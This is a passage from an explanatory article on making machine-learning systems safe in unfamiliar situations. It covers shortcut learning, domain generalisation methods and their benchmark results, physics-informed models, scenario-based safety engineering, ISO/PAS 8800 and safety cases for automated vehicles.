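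Dietterich recommends counting near misses as well as accidents. Some near misses, such as those involving very hard braking, are easy to detect, but others look like successes. Suppose a car has to stay 2 metres from pedestrians, and a pedestrian jumps out of its way. The car measures more than 2 metres between them and records no problem. To recognise the near miss, the software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had kept walking, and Dietterich says AI still needs methods for this.

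Continuous sampling can capture situations that nobody imagined, but only after a vehicle has met them and the system has flagged them. If a situation arises once in 100 million miles, a fleet that drives two million miles a week will meet it about once a year. The first car to meet it has to rely on its existing training. This may be acceptable if the likely result is a dented bumper, but not if it is a reactor meltdown.

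### Learning rules that favour stable features

If a shortcut works throughout the data, collecting more of the same data will not remove it. Researchers in domain generalisation try to remove shortcuts by changing how models learn. They divide the training data into environments, such as different hospitals or power plants, and look for features that are reliable in all of them.

Ordinary training pools the environments and minimises the average loss. Group-weighted training gives more weight to environments where the model does badly, with the aim of making the worst result as good as possible:

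minimise over f: max over e of Rₑ(f)

Here Rₑ(f) is the average loss of model f in environment e. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) uses two rules to illustrate the difference between ordinary and group-weighted training. The first rule is wrong 30% of the time in every environment, while the second is always right in half of the environments and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error is lower, at 25%, whereas group-weighted training selects the first, whose error is 30% everywhere.

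*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, introduced a stricter method that treats a model as two parts. One part, Φ, extracts features from the input, and the other, w, turns the features into an answer. Training minimises the total loss under a condition:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier for the features Φ in every environment e

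Suppose engineers train a leak detector on data from two plants, and half the cases at each plant are leaks.

| Reading | Correct at plant 1 | Correct at plant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure | 90% | 90% |
| Humidity | 99% | 89% |

Humidity predicts leaks correctly 94% of the time on average, so ordinary training relies mainly on it. But a rise in humidity means a 99% chance of a leak at plant 1 and an 89% chance at plant 2, so no single classifier that uses humidity is best at both. A fall in pressure means a 90% chance at both plants, so invariant risk minimisation uses pressure and ignores humidity. This lowers accuracy at the two plants, but the detector will still be right 90% of the time at a third plant where humidity is no better than a guess, as long as pressure is equally reliable there.

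The method works only if the shortcut's reliability varies between environments. If predictions from humidity had been correct 94% of the time at both plants, the method would have kept humidity as a predictor. The method also could not have helped the leak detector whose pressure and humidity readings agreed in every training case.

The condition on w is hard to enforce in a neural network, so researchers usually replace it with a penalty. They fix w at 1 and measure whether making the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in any environment:

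minimise over Φ: Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rₑ(w·Φ) at w = 1)²]

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. A model can incur a low penalty and still use the shortcut. *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors* (2021) describes a classifier that scores nearly as well as possible under this objective, but uses stable features only for common inputs and behaves like an ordinarily trained model on rare ones. Such a model could still rely on the shortcut in an accident.

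#### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) compared ordinary training with eight alternatives, including invariant risk minimisation, which they had helped to invent. They used seven collections of images, each divided into environments such as photographs, sketches and cartoons. They held out one environment at a time, trained on the others and gave every method the same networks and the same amount of tuning. After training 45,900 networks, they found that no alternative beat the average accuracy of ordinary training by more than one percentage point.

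One collection contains coloured handwritten digits, in which colour is a shortcut whose reliability changes between environments. Results on these digits depended heavily on how the researchers chose each method's settings, such as penalty strength.

| Method | Average for all seven collections | Coloured digits, settings chosen with data from the training environments | Coloured digits, settings chosen with data from the hidden environment |
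|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group-weighted training | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

Invariant risk minimisation had a clear advantage only when the researchers could use data from the hidden environment to choose its settings. Developers have no such data for an unforeseen accident. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also point out that each method assumes something stays the same in new environments, and nobody can test that assumption in advance.

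Later researchers argued that the tests were partly to blame. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), ordinary training does well on many popular tests because they leave out the changes that make shortcuts harmful. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds that an average over many unfamiliar cases can hide groups of cases in which shortcuts do cause failures. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) reports that, under the least favourable change in the digits' colours, the expected loss was about 0.95 for ordinary training, 0.90 for group-weighted training and 0.65 for invariant risk minimisation, which is much better but still poor.

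Large-scale pretraining makes fair tests harder to design because web data may already include the supposedly new environments, as Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*.

Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of data. Overall, the specialised methods were only slightly better than ordinary training. The difference was larger in diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound under new operating conditions, where ordinary training scored 69.9% and the best specialised method 78.2%. Networks trained directly on the new conditions scored 99.9%. The method that did worst on motors was among the best at recognising actions in kitchen videos, so a method's results on one task were a poor guide to its results on another.

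Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, blame the disappointing results on theory that assumes many varied environments, which accident records rarely provide. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) proves that pooling the data is not the best approach when the correct answer to the same input differs between environments. A model can do better in such cases if it receives information about which environment it is in. Describing the fault to the power-grid model helped for a similar reason.

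### Building physical laws into a model

Physics-informed learning gives a model knowledge that should remain true outside its training data. Developers can add simulated examples, design the model so that it cannot break a physical law, or penalise violations during training. With a penalty, the loss becomes

total loss = error on the training data + λ · size of the violation

Suppose a water tank has a surface area of 10 m². Water flows in at 2 m³ per minute and out at 3 m³ per minute, so the level must fall by 0.1 metres per minute. If the model predicts a fall of 0.04 metres per minute, its error is 0.06, and training adds λ · 0.06² to the loss. This calculation does not require a measured water level, so developers can apply the penalty to combinations of flows missing from their data.

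A suitable design can rule out violations that a penalty would only discourage. For example, a network whose output can never decrease cannot predict that a crack in a metal part will shrink.

Physical laws can help a model make accurate predictions beyond its training data. *The Machine Learning Approach to Moment Closure Relations for Plasma* (2025) describes a network that trained on only the early part of a simulation and accurately predicted how a plasma wave would fade later on. But that problem had only one spatial dimension, and nobody had tested the approach beyond its training data in two or three dimensions.

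The evidence from industrial machinery is weaker than the number of studies suggests. In *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, Braun, Raible and Huber (August 2026) reviewed 212 studies that used physics-informed models to detect faults or predict wear. The studies consistently reported that these models predicted better than conventional ones. But only a minority compared a physics-informed model with an otherwise identical one that lacked the physics, so much of the improvement may have come from larger networks or more careful engineering.

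Braun and colleagues found that most of the studies tested new cases within the range of conditions in the training data, and almost none tested true out-of-distribution generalisation. In one of the more encouraging studies, a model trained on carbon-fibre sheets with one arrangement of layers detected damage in sheets with other arrangements much better than an ordinary network did.

The review also warns that the effect of wider training data can be mistaken for better generalisation. Suppose an ordinary model trains on measurements from a pump at 20–60% of its maximum load, while a physics-informed model also trains on simulated data for loads up to 100%. If researchers test both at 90%, the physics-informed model will probably be more accurate, but only the ordinary model is being tested outside its training range. A fair comparison would give both models the simulated data or test both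 outside the simulated range.

Another problem is that researchers sometimes use the test data without meaning to. In one study, the researchers fitted the constants in their physical laws to the whole dataset before setting aside the test cases.

Physical knowledge can also mislead a model if an accident involves a process that the equations leave out. If the water tank cracks, the water will fall faster than the equation allows, but the penalty will have trained the model to expect the slower fall. *Generalization bounds and sample complexity for remaining useful life prediction* (2026) notes that earlier analyses had not established when a wrong physical model does more harm than good.

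### Dividing the operational domain into scenarios

Engineers can also restrict a system to conditions that they have analysed in detail. Dietterich recommends fitting machine learning into the usual process of safety engineering:

1. Define the operational domain.
2. Divide it into scenarios.
3. Identify the hazards in each scenario, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
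5. Design the system to meet that limit, and check that it does.

Developers then deliberately collect data for every scenario, instead of combining whatever data they can find. They want the model to be accurate in each scenario, however rare.

Dividing the domain also makes it possible to set a separate target for each scenario. For a lorry on a motorway, Dietterich gives an acceptable risk of one death in 10⁸ hours. Suppose engineers divide this equally among 100 scenarios, so that each may cause one death in 10¹⁰ hours. The 3/p rule then gives the number of trials they need:

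| How often the scenario occurs | Acceptable chance of a death each time | Trials needed without a fatal failure |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |
| Once in a million hours | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

The rarer scenario needs fewer trials because the lorry seldom faces it. Ordinary driving would take 30 billion hours to provide those 30,000 trials, so engineers would have to stage or simulate them. The calculation works only for scenarios on the list, and only if every trial accurately represents the real scenario.

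### ISO/PAS 8800 and safety cases

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies this kind of process to AI in production road vehicles. Engineers use it alongside two older standards. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, and ISO 21448 covers harm from systems that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses heavily on data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers have to link each safety requirement for the AI to requirements for the dataset, in both directions. For example, a requirement to detect wheelchair users at night should lead to a requirement for night-time images of them. An engineer who later finds that these images are missing can use the link to identify which safety requirement is in doubt. Developers also have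 to look for gaps in the data throughout its life and keep managing risks after the vehicle is in use.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI. This is hard to do for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. A limit of one death in 10⁸ hours does not determine how many pedestrians a camera may miss, because that also depends on the car's speed, its brakes and its other sensors.

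The evidence that developers collect goes into the vehicle's safety case. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses the claim that it has to support as a contract:

for every input i: if the assumptions A(i) hold, the output satisfies the guarantee G(i)

For a pedestrian detector, the assumptions might include a speed limit and a clean camera lens. The guarantee might be that the detector finds every pedestrian within braking distance at least once in any five successive images. Nobody can check every possible input, so engineers have to infer that the claim is true from four kinds of evidence:

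- **Measured failures:** how often the complete system fails in representative tests.
- **Known weaknesses:** how the model's errors are distributed, for example whether it tends to miss the same pedestrian in several images in a row.
- **Safeguards during use:** what share of the model's errors the runtime monitors and other sensors catch.
- **Design decisions:** how the developers chose the model, its training data and the limits on its use.

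Burton calls the remaining step from this evidence to the claim a "leap of faith", which engineers should make as small as possible. They cannot remove it, partly because nobody knows exactly how often each situation occurs on real roads. If the argument is still too weak, they can improve the model, add safeguards or narrow the range of permitted scenarios, then reassess the system. Burton expects many applications to need tighter restrictions before engineers can make a convincing case.

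### Structural differences inside the permitted domain

Engineers usually define a car's permitted domain by observable conditions, such as weather, road type and speed. A power cut changes none of these, but the car then has to obey a police officer instead of the traffic lights. Similarly, a reactor may be running at a permitted power level when a steam generator tube ruptures. Restrictions based on observable conditions therefore mainly exclude surface differences and may leave structural differences, which can be more dangerous, inside the permitted domain.

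The National Academies point out that a learned component is valid only if its training data vary in every important way that new situations might, and that nobody can check this before the system is in use. An engineer who does not know that a variable matters will leave it out of both the training data and the definition of the domain.

Hazard analysis can help because it starts from possible harm rather than from conditions such as the weather. Reactor engineers know that tubes can rupture, so they can list this as a hazard and require an instrument that detects it. Car designers can add "the traffic lights are working" to the conditions for automated driving, but the car then has to recognise when the lights fail. Hazard analysis still covers only the events that somebody thought of.

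Limits on what a system can do depend less on such a list. A car that drives at 10 m/s instead of 20 m/s has a quarter of the kinetic energy and a quarter of the braking distance, whatever caused the emergency. But low speed would be dangerous on a motorway, and it makes a car less useful everywhere.

General-purpose AI is harder to restrict in these ways. Dietterich notes that it has no defined operational domain except in narrow applications, and that the technology changes frequently, which alters what it can do and what harm it can cause. Dietterich recommends treating the design of any engineered system as permanently unfinished and being ready to resume design work whenever a new hazard appears.
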